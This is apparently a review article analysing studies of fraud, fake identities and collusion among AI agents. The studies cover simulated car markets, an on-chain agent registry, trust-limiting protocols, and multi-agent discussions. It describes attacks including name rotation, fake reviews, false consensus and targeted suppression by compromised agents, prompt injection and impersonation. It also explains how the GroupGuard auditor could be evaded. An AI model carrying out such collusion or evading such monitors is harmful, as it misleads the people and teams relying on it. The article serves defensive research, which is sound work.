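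The researchers also looked at the gap in reputation between honest and fake sellers. A wide gap suggests that buyers' votes are identifying the frauds, but rotation makes the gap hard to interpret because the worst names keep disappearing from the average. In the simplified example above, a fraudulent name has an average reputation of 0.55 when it makes a sale. If honest sellers have 0.9, the gap is 0.35. If the fraudster were stuck with one name, its reputation would eventually fall to zero and the gap would be 0.9. A narrow gap could therefore mean either that the fraudster deceives buyers or that buyers catch it so often that it keeps changing names.

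### The Economic Alignment Score

Karten, Crow and Jin combine their results into an Economic Alignment Score, which is meant to show how well a model preserves a healthy market. The score has four components: stability, integrity, welfare and profitability. Each is the model's result divided by the best result among the models tested. The score also covers Agent Bazaar's other market, the Crash, in which competing firms undercut one another until many go bankrupt.

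The researchers' own trained 9-billion-parameter model ranked first of 20 models with a score of 0.79. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.38. Larger models did not reliably do better. Mistral 7B scored 0.57, while Hermes 4 405B, more than fifty times its size, scored 0.18.

A single score makes models easy to rank, but it doesn't show how easily a fake seller can deceive each one. GPT-5.4 might have scored poorly because it bought fraudulent cars or because it set bad prices in the Crash. If the four components had equal weight, a model with 0.8 on all of them would get the same overall score as a model with 1.0 on three and 0.2 on integrity, although the first would be the better choice for buying cars.

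The score is also relative, and the researchers acknowledge that new models can shift existing scores. If a newcomer achieves twice the welfare of the previous leader, the old leader's welfare component falls from 1.0 to 0.5. With equal weights, that would take 0.125 off its total even though its behaviour hasn't changed. The researchers' own model also had the advantage of training in the same two simulations used for the ranking.

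### Sceptical buyers

Some buyers received instructions to act as a "Skeptical Guardian". The instructions list typical prices for each quality of car and warn that some sellers misrepresent what they sell. They tell the buyer to weigh the description, the seller's reputation and its own experience, and to pass if no listing offers good value. With six fake sellers, these instructions reduced fraudulent revenue by about 30 per cent.

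That is a useful reduction for a few sentences of instructions, but it doesn't show that buyers became better at recognising fraud. If they had bought 30 per cent fewer cars from everyone, fraudulent revenue would also have fallen by 30 per cent. Distinguishing the two explanations requires checking whether honest sellers' revenue fell too.

The researchers then trained a buyer based on Qwen 3.5 9B by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The reward was 40 per cent for detecting fake sellers, 30 per cent for consumer surplus and 30 per cent for the health of the market. Without the reward for surplus, the buyer might have learned to refuse every car. It trained in a market with eleven ordinary buyers, and the number of fake sellers increased as it improved.

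Its detection rate was 92 per cent after training, up from 88 per cent before. Some of this small gain may be noise, since the rate moved between 87 and 95 per cent during training. But the average number of fake sellers rose from three to about seven over the same period, so even keeping the rate steady would have been an achievement.

A buyer with a high detection rate can still buy many bad cars if most sellers are fake. The trained buyer's purchase rate was 11 per cent for fake sellers and between 17 and 33 per cent for honest ones. If these are shares of the listings it considered, and the honest rate is 25 per cent, then with three fake sellers out of twelve, about 13 per cent of the cars it bought would be fraudulent. With nine fake sellers, the figure would be 57 per cent, even though the buyer would judge each listing as well as before.

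The fraudster also used the same fixed model throughout and did not adapt to the trained buyer. The researchers say they have not tested markets in which agents keep adapting. The buyer may have learned to recognise the fake sellers' five writing styles, in which case a fraudster could defeat it by writing differently.

### What the experiment shows about extra names

The smallest attack in the experiment uses three names. Without a run at K = 1, the experiment can't measure how much a fraudster gains from its second and third names, or how much damage one dishonest seller with rotation would do alone.

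Larger values of K create a different problem because the market always has 12 sellers, and every fake seller replaces an honest one. The fraudster's share of revenue would therefore grow quickly even if the fake sellers did not help one another. Suppose each fake seller earns one twentieth as much as an honest one, however many fake sellers there are. The table shows the fraudster's share of revenue on this assumption, first when fake sellers replace honest ones and then when they join a market that keeps all 12 honest sellers.

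| Fake names | Revenue share if they replace honest sellers | Revenue share if they join twelve honest sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 6 | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 9 | 13.0% | 3.6% |

The middle column matches the reported results, which were below 5 per cent for three names and 10 to 17 per cent for nine. The measured increase is what one would expect if coordination gave each name no advantage. The revenue figures are therefore not evidence that coordination helped, though they don't prove it was useless, since other assumptions would also fit them.

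Replacing honest sellers also reduces trade directly. If each buyer sees a random five of the twelve listings, even a buyer with perfect judgement would have no honest seller to bid on 16 per cent of the time at K = 9, and less than 1 per cent of the time at K = 6. Some of the fall in bids would then have happened even if the fraud had made nobody more suspicious. A run with three honest sellers and no fraudsters would show how much of the fall was due to having fewer honest sellers.

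Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, avoided the replacement problem by adding attackers to a market of 18 trading agents, raising the number of attackers from 0 to 4, 8 and then 16 during a run. A drawback is that the honest agents had more experience by the time the later attackers arrived. In a second set of tests, they measured damage by what the honest agents lost. The most effective of six attack designs reduced the honest agents' utility by 13.3 per cent in a market where a neutral mediator could carry out trades. This measure is closer to harm than the attackers' revenue because it includes the gains lost from trades that never took place.

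Agent Bazaar also has no runs with several independent fraudsters. The sellers in Lei and colleagues' market are a partial substitute, because they had no common principal. When only reputation restrained them, about 13 per cent of their sales were fraudulent (45.8 of 357). The goods and models were different, so this rate can't be compared directly with the car market's, but it shows that substantial fraud can arise without anyone coordinating it. A fairer test would keep the honest sellers the same and compare one principal behind six names with six separate fraudsters, all of whom can rotate their names.

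The simulation probably understates the danger of fake identities in one respect. All twelve buyers are genuine, so the principal cannot buy its own cars and vote for itself, but fraudsters in real registries of agents can forge feedback as well as identities.

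## Fake feedback in a public registry of AI agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents and recording feedback about them on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026. An agent that wants to hire an unfamiliar one can look it up in the registry and see how earlier clients rated it. *AgentValve* reports more than 550,000 registered identities by October 2026.

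The researchers knew which sellers were fake in the simulated car market, but in this registry the reviewers may be fake too, and researchers have to use transaction records to infer which ones are.

### Why fake reviews are cheap

An agent's registry entry consists of a number and a link to a file describing its services. A piece of feedback consists of a score and up to two labels for what the score measures, such as reliability or response time. The standard also provides for independent checks of an agent's work. However, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working version of that part on the three blockchains it studied.

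Anyone with a blockchain address can submit feedback, and software can create any number of addresses. No authority checks who is behind them, which is the situation Douceur analysed. Reviewers pay no deposit and don't have to show that they have used the agent. The only rule is that an agent's registered owner or operator cannot rate it, but an owner can get around this by sending a little money to a new address and rating the agent from there. The median fee for submitting feedback was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and 0.27 cents on Base.

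A single review can greatly lower an agent's score, because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average of ratings that can be almost any size. If an agent has nine ratings of 90, a tenth rating of −810 brings its average to zero. The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero too.

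Restricting scores to a range of 0 to 100 would make the averages of agents with many ratings harder to manipulate. An agent with ten ratings and an average of 80 would need ten more ratings of 100 to reach 90. But those ten ratings would cost less than three cents on Base, and most agents have so few ratings that one or two fake ones are enough to manipulate their average.

The standard's designers warn in the specification that fake identities can distort the raw average, and they tell users to choose which reviewers to count instead of relying on it. They expect separate systems for rating reviewers to emerge, but according to Xiong and colleagues, none exist yet.

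### Who wrote the feedback

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on the three blockchains from launch until 13 May 2026, covering 173,473 agents and about 155,000 feedback records. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3 per cent on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BSC and 15 per cent on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service.

A new blockchain address needs money for fees, so someone has to send it some. To find fake reviewers, the researchers traced each reviewer's first funds back through earlier addresses and flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source, even when those reviewers were on different blockchains.

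| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share of rated agents with any flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Share of rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
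| Median change in score after removal, where other feedback remained | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

The percentage of reviewers who were flagged can differ widely from the percentage of feedback they wrote. On Ethereum, a large majority of reviewers were flagged, but they wrote less than half of the feedback. On BSC, a smaller majority were flagged, but they wrote nearly all of it. One address on BSC had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of that blockchain's feedback.

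### Scores without the flagged feedback

For most rated agents on BSC and Base, removing the flagged feedback leaves no score, so a client who distrusts these reviewers learns nothing about the agent.

Among agents that still have other feedback once the flagged reviews are removed, scores fall on Ethereum and rise on BSC, so the flagged reviewers had been inflating scores on Ethereum and lowering them on BSC. The low scores on BSC could be an attack on competitors, but the group of 20 reviewers gave a score of 70 in 73 per cent of its records. A program that gives the same middling score to hundreds of agents would lower the average of any agent with better ratings, even if the program's operator did not mean to harm that agent.

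The inflation on Ethereum was concentrated among agents that a client could hire. Of the 253 rated agents with a valid description and a listed service, 81.0 per cent had flagged feedback, compared with 8.8 per cent of rated agents with no link to a description. For the 144 of those 253 agents that had both flagged and unflagged feedback, removing the flagged records lowered the median score by 15.9 points.

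This pattern does not appear on Base, where 94.4 per cent of rated agents with a listed service had received flagged feedback, as had 98.5 per cent of those with no link to a description. A high score brings no customers to an empty entry, so much of this feedback probably had a purpose other than cheating clients. Xiong and colleagues think it looks like automated seeding of reputations. They did not measure whether manipulated scores cost anyone money.

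### What a shared funder proves

The researchers cannot say how many of the flagged reviewers were honest, because no one outside knows who owns the addresses. Two strangers who withdraw cryptocurrency from the same exchange may well have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as funders but describe no similar exclusion for exchanges. Platforms for AI agents could cause the same problem. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. If a platform like this also paid its users' first fees, those users would all look like one reviewer.

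The table shows what the true share of fake reviewers would be at different error rates, assuming the method catches every fake reviewer but also flags some independent ones.

| Share of independent reviewers flagged by mistake | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 59% | 91% |
| One in five | 67% | 49% | 88% |
| One in two | 47% | 18% | 81% |

The finding for Base would hold even if the method were poor. The finding for BSC is fragile, partly because there were only 76 reviewers, but the behaviour of the group of 20 provides separate evidence. On its busiest day, the group submitted 6,295 records, or one every 14 seconds, so these were clearly not 20 people writing reviews. They could still belong to a company that runs automated checks and reports the results honestly. In that case, the feedback deserves some weight, but as one opinion instead of 20.

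The method also misses some fake reviewers. One operator on Base used a smart contract to fund 80 addresses. Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the addresses made no further transactions. On its own, the method would not have connected these addresses, because it excludes smart contracts as funders. An attacker could also avoid detection by funding each address from a different exchange.

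Asking for proof of payment would filter feedback better if someone checked the proof. The registry does not compare it with actual payments, so reviewers can write anything in the proof-of-payment field. On Base, 0.6 per cent of feedback came with a claimed proof of payment. Flagged reviewers wrote 92.6 per cent of that feedback, the same share as for feedback without any evidence.

### Limiting how far trust can flow

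Another approach works without determining which identities are fake. Each participant extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a payment to a stranger goes through only if one or more chains of trust between the two can together cover the full amount. Long before there were AI agents, researchers used this idea against spam, fake votes and marketplace fraud.

Take a small network in which A, B and C are honest and A wants to buy something.

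| Link | Capacity |
|---|---|
| A to B | 10 |
| A to C | 10 |
| B to the attacker's first name | 5 |
| C to the attacker's second name | 3 |

Every route from A to the attacker crosses one of the last two links, so the attacker's group can draw at most 8 units. The attacker can create ten thousand more names and link them to each other with capacities of 1,000, but the limit stays at 8 because none of the new links starts from an honest agent.

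If the attacker deceives a fourth honest agent, D, into adding a link of 4, the limit for the whole group rises to 12. If A trusts D for 10 units, A alone could lose all 12. If A trusts D for only 1 unit, A could lose at most 9, although D would still be risking 4. The attacker therefore gains more by deceiving one honest agent than by creating any number of fake names.

*AgentValve* applies this idea to payments between AI agents. In its protocol, an attacker can gain such a link by doing good work. When a buyer reports that it is satisfied, the protocol adds a link from the buyer to the seller equal to the payment. A seller that delivers 4 units of honest work can therefore cheat someone out of 4 units later.

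Each payment reserves the capacity it uses, so an attacker can't use the same 8 units for two payments at once. If the buyer complains, the protocol removes that capacity permanently. If the buyer doesn't notice the fraud before the deadline, the protocol releases the capacity and the attacker can use it again. Three successive 8-unit frauds that go unnoticed could therefore cost 24 units, despite the limit of 8. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee covers the amount at risk at any one moment, not the total loss over time.

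A new seller has no links, so it can buy its first one from a set of starting agents that the protocol assumes to be honest. The non-refundable fee equals the link's capacity. A seller that splits a fee of 8 among a thousand names still gets only 8 units of capacity in total.

### How AgentValve performed

AgentValve was tested on artificial networks and on one built from Ethereum transactions, which had 1,055 participants and 1,628 links. Parts of each network were treated as under the attacker's control, and between one and 10,000 fake identities were attached. With AgentValve, the amount at risk did not change as fake identities were added. Under two simpler policies, one that added up positive reviews and one that added up reported payments, it grew in proportion to the number of identities.

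This shows that the software enforces its limit, but the test was easy. The simulated attackers added identities only on their own side of the network, where extra identities are mathematically guaranteed to have no effect. They did not try to win new links from honest agents, which is how a real attacker would raise the limit.

The protection also blocks some honest trade. When the developers sampled 100 payments on the Ethereum network, at most 50 went through. Another 44 could not have gone through under any settings because the links lacked capacity. On denser artificial networks nearly all payments succeeded, so the problem may shrink as agents trade more. Approving a typical payment costs between 4 and 21 cents at Ethereum prices, which is too much for very small purchases.

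### Attacks by dishonest buyers

Because complaints remove capacity, a dishonest buyer can use them to damage trust between honest agents. *AgentValve* treats this attack as the complement of fraud by sellers.

For example, an attacker buys 5 units of service from an honest agent, B, and praises it, which creates a link of 5 from the attacker to B. The attacker then sends 5 units to a second name of its own, along a route through B and two other honest agents, C and D, and complains about the service. The protocol removes 5 units from the link between B and C and 5 from the link between C and D. The second payment cost the attacker only fees, because the money went to itself. The attacker has destroyed 10 units of trust between honest agents for the original 5 units, which also bought a real service. It has also used up its own links at both ends of the route and must earn new ones before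 repeating the attack.

A second name is useful here, unlike in fraud by sellers, because the attacker gets its money back. The protocol limits the damage by capping the length of routes. With a maximum of 16 links, the worst simulated attack destroyed 15 units of honest capacity for every unit by which the attacker had gained entry. Routes on the Ethereum network had weaker links, and the average damage peaked at 3.6 units.

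Shorter routes reduce this damage but block more honest payments. When the developers allowed only one route of at most two links per payment, 13 of the 100 sampled payments went through. A dishonest buyer can also tie up capacity without complaining, by letting each reservation run until the deadline and then making another.

### The price of first place

Ramji and colleagues measure security by the least an attacker must spend to reach a given rank in a buyer's recommendations. Their rating system, Anduin, infers trust from past payments. They had data on 66 million payments made between March and August 2026 through x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for online services automatically. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

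Suppose a buyer has spent $4 with a translation service. Two other customers of that service also use a provider that is new to the buyer. One has spent $8 with each business, and the other has spent $1 with each. Anduin's basic version caps the new provider's rating at the buyer's own $4 of spending, so the rating is 4. The researchers' preferred version multiplies the $4 by the number of shared customers, which raises the rating to 8.

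An attacker can invent customers for its own provider and get back whatever they pay it, but it can't recover what they must also pay the translation service. To reach a rating of 8, the attacker has to spend at least $8 with businesses the buyer already uses, however many fake customers it creates. If the system only counted shared customers, each fake customer would need to make just two tiny payments.

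To test this, the researchers rated providers on 90 days of payments, then looked at what buyers did over the next 30 days. Of 136,646 buyers, 813 tried an established provider they had not used before. For these 813, the researchers calculated the cheapest way to put a fraudulent provider in first place.

| Buyers targeted | Their total spending | Attack cost when counting shared customers | Attack cost under Anduin |
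|---|---|---|---|
| The largest | $12,612 | $1.86 | $291 (2.3% of spending) |
| The largest 79 | $37,566 | $53 | $5,490 (14.6%) |
| All 813 | $41,331 | $358 | $8,259 (20.0%) |

Anduin makes the attack on all 813 buyers about 23 times as expensive, with almost no loss of accuracy. With the settings used for the table, its first recommendation matched the buyer's next choice 22.8 per cent of the time, compared with 23.2 per cent when recommendations were based on counting shared customers.

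However, the 20 per cent figure obscures how cheaply an attacker could target one buyer that accounted for almost a third of the spending. Reaching first place on that buyer's list would cost only 2.3 per cent of what the buyer spent. Including the 734 smallest buyers adds $2,769 to the cost of the attack but only $3,765 to the spending it targets, so a sensible attacker would leave them out. Aiming for the top 25 instead of first place would also cost much less, at $554 for all 813 buyers.

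The guarantee assumes that the attacker owns none of the businesses the buyer already uses. If the buyer has spent $1 at a service that the attacker secretly owns, fake customers can pay that service and the attacker keeps the money. Under the formula for the preferred version, each fake customer could then add up to $1 to the rating for about 3.4 cents in fees, so the buyer's purchase does the same kind of damage as D's link in the small network. The basic version would limit the total through that service to $1, however many fake customers there were.

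Cost is a practical measure because nobody has to know which accounts are fake, but it doesn't measure harm. An attack that costs $8,259 is worthwhile only if it brings in more than that, and first place on a list does not guarantee a sale. Xiong and colleagues come closer to comparing cost with income for the ERC-8004 registry. On Base, pushing a typical agent's score past 90 cost 0.27 cents, while the median agent among those with traceable payments had received 70 cents. An attack could therefore easily pay for itself, but this doesn't show how often one did.

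### Rankings based on private reports

Anduin works only if payments are public. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes a ranking, AgentRank-UC, for markets where agents' dealings with each other are private. Each agent regularly reports how often it used other agents and how well they performed, and the ranking combines usage with competence.

Colluding agents could call one another repeatedly to look popular. The proposal lets agents confirm how many calls they received, but this doesn't help when both sides lie, because their numbers will match. Random audits are more promising. If an auditor checks 5 per cent of reported relationships in each period, the chance of checking at least one of a ring's 20 fake relationships is 64 per cent. At 1 per cent, the chance is only 18 per cent. The auditor must then detect the fake, which requires evidence beyond the two agents'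 own reports.

New names start with little influence and gain more over time, which makes switching names less attractive. Agents that can prove who they are start with more influence.

### Tying agents to people

The most direct remedy is to require a verified person or organisation behind every agent. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Binding Agent ID* that this is the only workable basis for accountability, because an AI system has no legal standing and somebody must answer for what it does. In their design, the owner unlocks the agent with a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, and a public record links the agent to the owner's verified identity. The agent also proves cryptographically that it is running the program its owner registered.

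With such a system, the registry could treat the 20 reviewers on BSC as one, if they did belong to one person. It could also stop owners from rating their own agents through new addresses. But the system would have to show that two names belong to different people, which is harder than showing that each belongs to somebody. It would not stop real people from colluding, and an agent hijacked by a malicious email would probably still pass, since it would be running the registered program. As Ramji and colleagues point out, credentials also certify only who someone is, not whether their service is any good.

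Lin and colleagues protect privacy with zero-knowledge proofs, which let owners show that they have passed an identity check without revealing their names. However, each agent's public record points to its owner's identity record, so anyone can see which agents belong to the same owner. If one agent reveals the owner's name, for instance through a delivery address, anyone can trace the other agents' activity to that person too, and the records stay on the blockchain permanently. Hiding the connection would protect the owner, but it would also hide that the agents' reviews came from one source, unless the registry used some further cryptographic method.

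Identity checks would make the registry less open, because the organisations that run them decide which documents to accept and whom to turn away. ERC-8004 currently lets anyone register an agent, but people without recognised papers, or in countries these organisations don't serve, would be shut out. A full identity check is also excessive for a one-cent purchase. The standard's designers intended participants to demand stronger evidence as the value at stake rises, so a market could leave small purchases open to anonymous agents and require a verified owner only for large ones.

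## Lone attackers and colluding groups inside agent discussions

Identity checks don't stop an attacker who has compromised genuine agents. Suppose a company has five agents discuss a problem and agree on one answer, but an attacker has rewritten the instructions of two of them. The company would want to know how often these two agents can lead the team to a wrong answer, and whether they succeed more often by working together.

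*GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two attackers that follow a joint plan with two that act separately. It also presents a defence that looks for agents working together.

### Three ways to mislead a team

The joint plans draw on sociological research into conformity and group behaviour. In a false consensus attack, the attackers keep endorsing each other so that a wrong answer seems to have wide support, and they question the members who object. This works like the fake audit on Microsoft's network, except that the agents vouching for each other are real members of the team.

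In targeted suppression, the attackers choose one honest member and challenge whatever it says, right or wrong, until the others stop listening to it. This could be effective in a team where only one agent knows the answer. In group exclusion, the attackers support each other and reject all others' suggestions, which makes it hard for the team to reach a sound decision.

Tao and colleagues illustrate how a shared plan can help attackers. In their example, a team of agents is deciding whether to remove a necessary safety check from a program. If two attackers give unrelated arguments for removing it, an honest agent refutes both arguments with facts, but if the attackers back each other up, they win over an honest agent.

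The attackers see only the public conversation, not the other agents' private instructions or the workings of their models. They can mislead the team by what they write, but they can't alter its software or records. Each attacker knows from the start who its partner is.

### Two attackers with and without a plan

Each team had five agents with different roles, such as expert, evaluator and decision maker, and held up to three rounds of discussion. In the main experiment, every agent could read every other agent's messages. The teams answered 100 questions from each of five collections: multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), three sets of arithmetic problems, and short programming tasks (HumanEval). An attack succeeded if it misled the team into giving a wrong answer.

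For comparison, the researchers used two attacks in which the attackers had no joint plan. In one, both attackers confidently stated false facts. In the other, their instructions gave them both a disruptive personality.

| Attack by two of five agents | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts, no joint plan | 31.6% | 32.4% | 47.4% |
| Disruptive personality, no joint plan | 28.0% | 32.8% | 26.8% |
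| False consensus | 46.4% | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| Targeted suppression | 42.8% | 50.6% | 47.8% |
| Group exclusion | 43.8% | 43.8% | 54.4% |

On average, the joint attacks succeeded about 15 percentage points more often than the separate ones, and this gap was similar for all three models. The gap was less consistent between specific attacks. With Qwen3-235B, targeted suppression succeeded only 0.4 points more often than stating false facts. Each figure in the table covers 500 questions, so a gap of less than about six points could easily be due to chance.

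The paper sometimes calls the separate attacks "single-agent attacks", but those attacks also used two attackers. This strengthens the experiment, because the joint attackers had no extra agents or speaking rounds. It also means the results can't show how much damage one attacker would do alone, or how much a second one adds.

The two sides had different instructions. The colluding agents had a particular wrong answer to promote and detailed advice on how to do it, such as claiming early that the team already agreed and keeping a professional tone. Some of their advantage may therefore come from better tactics or from sharing a target, which two attackers can do without coordinating during the discussion.

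The results for DeepSeek fit this explanation. A multiple-choice question with four options has only three wrong answers, so two separate attackers will often support the same one by chance, but an arithmetic problem has endless wrong answers, so they will rarely agree. False consensus beat false facts by only 2 points on the multiple-choice questions, but by 13 to 25 points on the arithmetic and programming tasks. However, Qwen3-235B does not show this pattern. Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving both attackers in each pair the same wrong answer and the same tactics, but telling only some pairs that they have a partner.

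The attackers' roles could also matter a lot, since a compromised decision maker could simply announce the wrong answer. Tao and colleagues do not say which roles the attackers held.

They also tried three layouts in which agents could read only some of the others' messages. The joint attacks still succeeded between 43.6 and 48.2 per cent of the time. The paper reports rates of 53.6 to 57.2 per cent when every agent could read every message, and concludes that attacks work best in that layout. But its main results for what appears to be the same model and layout are 42.8 to 46.4 per cent. If the lower figures are correct, the layout made little difference.

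### How GroupGuard looks for colluders

GroupGuard starts with an auditor, an extra agent that reads the whole conversation. The auditor labels each message as supporting another agent, challenging one, or giving neutral information. It then uses these labels to map which agents support or challenge which others, and how strongly.

The auditor then looks for suspicious groups. For false consensus, it finds groups of agents that support one another and scores each group by averaging its loyalty and aggression. Loyalty is the average strength of support between members, and aggression is the average strength of members' challenges to outsiders.

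For example, if agents A and B support each other with strengths of 0.9 and 0.7, their loyalty is 0.8. The two agents have six possible links to the three outsiders. If both challenge the same outsider with a strength of 0.9 and leave the others alone, their aggression is 1.8 divided by 6, or 0.3. The false consensus score is the average of 0.8 and 0.3, which is 0.55.

The score for group exclusion replaces aggression with the share of outsiders that the group challenges. A and B have challenged one of the three outsiders, so their score is 0.57. If they challenged all three, it would be 0.9.

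To detect targeted suppression, the auditor looks for a victim. An agent counts as one if it receives far more challenges than average, the challenges come from only a few agents, and the share of supportive messages it receives drops sharply. The auditor then treats the main challengers as suspects.

These conditions don't work well for a team of five if the auditor applies them as the paper describes. The default rule requires the number of challenges a victim receives to be at least two standard deviations above the mean. In a group of five, no member can exceed two standard deviations, and one can reach it only if the other four all receive the same lower number of challenges. Tao and colleagues also tried thresholds of three and four, which are impossible to reach in a team of five, but detection barely changed. They may have calculated the mean over more than one team, or other parts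 of the defence may account for most of the detection.

The rule about sources is meant to catch groups, but it would be more likely to catch an honest agent that keeps pointing out another agent's mistakes. It measures how widely the challenges are spread using entropy, which is zero if they all come from one agent and rises as more agents share them. Entropy below 0.6 counts as suspicious, so a single persistent critic gets the most suspicious score possible. Two attackers who divide the challenges equally have an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), so they pass.

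### Questions that expose an attacker

Suspects then answer multiple-choice questions about conflicts at work. For example, a colleague finds a bug in the agent's code, and the options range from thanking the colleague and fixing it to organising allies to defend the code. The more hostile the answer, the higher the suspicion score. GroupGuard tests candidate questions in advance on simulated agents whose loyalties are known, and keeps those that best separate attackers from honest agents.

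The auditor alone detected false consensus with 63.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.2 per cent when the questions followed. But an attacker that recognised the test could choose the polite answers. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might learn to imitate honest behaviour, and their experiments did not include attackers that adapted to the defence.

If a suspect fails the test, GroupGuard permanently stops its messages from reaching the rest of the team.

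GroupGuard's average detection accuracy ranged from 71.2 to 88.0 per cent, depending on the attack and the model. G-Safeguard, an earlier defence that must be trained on labelled examples, came within 2.4 percentage points of GroupGuard in every case and was slightly better in one, so GroupGuard's main advantage is that it needs no such training. AutoDefense, which uses several agents to judge the intent of messages, scored between 53.9 and 78.9 per cent. If accuracy is the share of agents labelled correctly, these figures make the defences look better than they are, because a system that never flagged any agent would score 60 per cent in a team of five with three honest agents.

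### Honest agents that the defence silences

GroupGuard's false alarms are easier to see from its precision, the share of accused agents that are really attackers. Its recall is the share of attackers it catches. Its worst results on both measures were for targeted suppression in programming tasks, with 71.2 per cent precision and 74.5 per cent recall. Its best were for group exclusion in the same tasks, with 90.1 per cent precision and 97.8 per cent recall.

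If these figures count individual agents, 100 teams would contain 200 attackers and 300 honest agents. GroupGuard would silence 149 attackers and about 60 honest agents in the worst case, and 196 attackers and about 21 honest agents in the best case. All these results come from teams that contained attackers. They don't measure how often the defence would accuse someone in a team where everyone was honest, which would be the usual situation for most companies.

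A team may still answer correctly after some of its honest agents are silenced. When DeepSeek agents faced a false consensus attack, the team's accuracy was 94.2 per cent after GroupGuard removed the agents it had flagged, close to its accuracy without an attack. Without the defence, the attack succeeded 46.4 per cent of the time.

The paper also reports that the defence raised accuracy in teams of 20 agents from 52.7–57.7 per cent to 83.2–88.0 per cent. But the three figures with the defence (83.2, 85.4 and 88.0) are identical to the detection accuracies for DeepSeek teams of five. All three are unlikely to match by chance, so they may be detection rates put in the wrong table by mistake. The result for five agents is better evidence that the defence helps a team to recover.

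### When colluders have to act

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined agents that could take simulated harmful actions, such as deleting a school's quiz records. Unlike a wrong answer, such an action can do harm without anyone relying on it. Each team had four agents and worked in education, law, finance, healthcare or news.

The researchers tried six kinds of attack. Two of them work through the user's request and need no hostile agent. Direct prompt injection adds a malicious instruction to the request, and impersonation adds a false claim that someone in authority has approved a harmful action. In indirect prompt injection, the method behind agent hijacking, the attacker plants the instruction in material that an agent reads.

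The other three attacks use compromised agents. A single "Byzantine" agent, named after the generals problem, gives the team false or useless results. Two colluding agents try to get around the team's safeguards. Two contradicting agents give conflicting advice so that the task fails.

The table shows success rates for impersonation, one rogue (Byzantine) agent and two colluding agents. The three numbers in each cell are for teams where a coordinator assigns the work, teams where agents take turns in a fixed order, and teams where each agent chooses who goes next.

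| Model | Impersonation (%) | One rogue agent (%) | Both colluders act (%) | At least one colluder acts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82 / 70 / 90 | 34 / 44 / 36 | 4 / 10 / 2 | 18 / 40 / 30 |
| GPT-4o | 78 / 88 / 92 | 38 / 48 / 28 | 2 / 6 / 4 | 14 / 48 / 26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78 / 98 / 94 | 20 / 26 / 38 | 2 / 10 / 2 | 20 / 40 / 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90 / 54 / 52 | 50 / 42 / 38 | 2 / 14 / 0 | 22 / 36 / 28 |
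| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 44 / 40 / 54 | 52 / 40 / 44 | 4 / 16 / 4 | 26 / 34 / 24 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 88 / 92 / 76 | 40 / 46 / 40 | 4 / 8 / 0 | 22 / 26 / 14 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 80 / 88 / 92 | 52 / 62 / 68 | 2 / 6 / 2 | 12 / 46 / 22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80 / 92 / 94 | 60 / 66 / 54 | 6 / 12 / 4 | 24 / 34 / 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78 / 86 / 84 | 56 / 64 / 58 | 12 / 14 / 2 | 30 / 18 / 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 / 94 / 92 | 34 / 36 / 70 | 4 / 34 / 8 | 28 / 20 / 10 |
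| Average | 78 / 80 / 82 | 44 / 47 / 47 | 4 / 13 / 3 | 22 / 34 / 22 |

Collusion was, on average, the least successful of the six attacks in all three kinds of team. Impersonation succeeded about 80 per cent of the time with no compromised agents, and direct prompt injection succeeded nearly as often.

The low rates for collusion are partly due to a stricter definition of success, which required both colluders to use their harmful tools. The last column shows how often at least one of them did so. By that measure, collusion still succeeded less often on average than a single rogue agent, but the two attacks were equally successful with GPT-4o in teams with fixed turns.

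Even this comparison uses different measures of success. The rogue agent succeeded if it misled the team or made the task fail, which is much easier than carrying out a particular harmful action. Some of the tasks might have failed without an attack. GPT-4o teams that were not attacked used 79 per cent of the tools they needed when a coordinator assigned the work, but only 49 per cent with fixed turns and 44 per cent when agents chose who went next.

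The colluders also had the advantage of being two instead of one, and with fixed turns they had twice as many chances to speak. Collusion may have been most successful in those teams because each colluder was sure of a turn, whereas a coordinator might never give one of them any work.

The differences between models are mostly too small to interpret. Each rate comes from 50 cases, so 4 per cent means two successful attacks, and the true rate could be from under 1 per cent to about 14 per cent. The highest rate for collusion, 34 per cent for Llama, must be wrong or measured differently, because Kavathekar and colleagues report that at least one colluder acted in only 20 per cent of the same cases. Without Llama, the average for collusion with fixed turns falls from 13 to 11 per cent.

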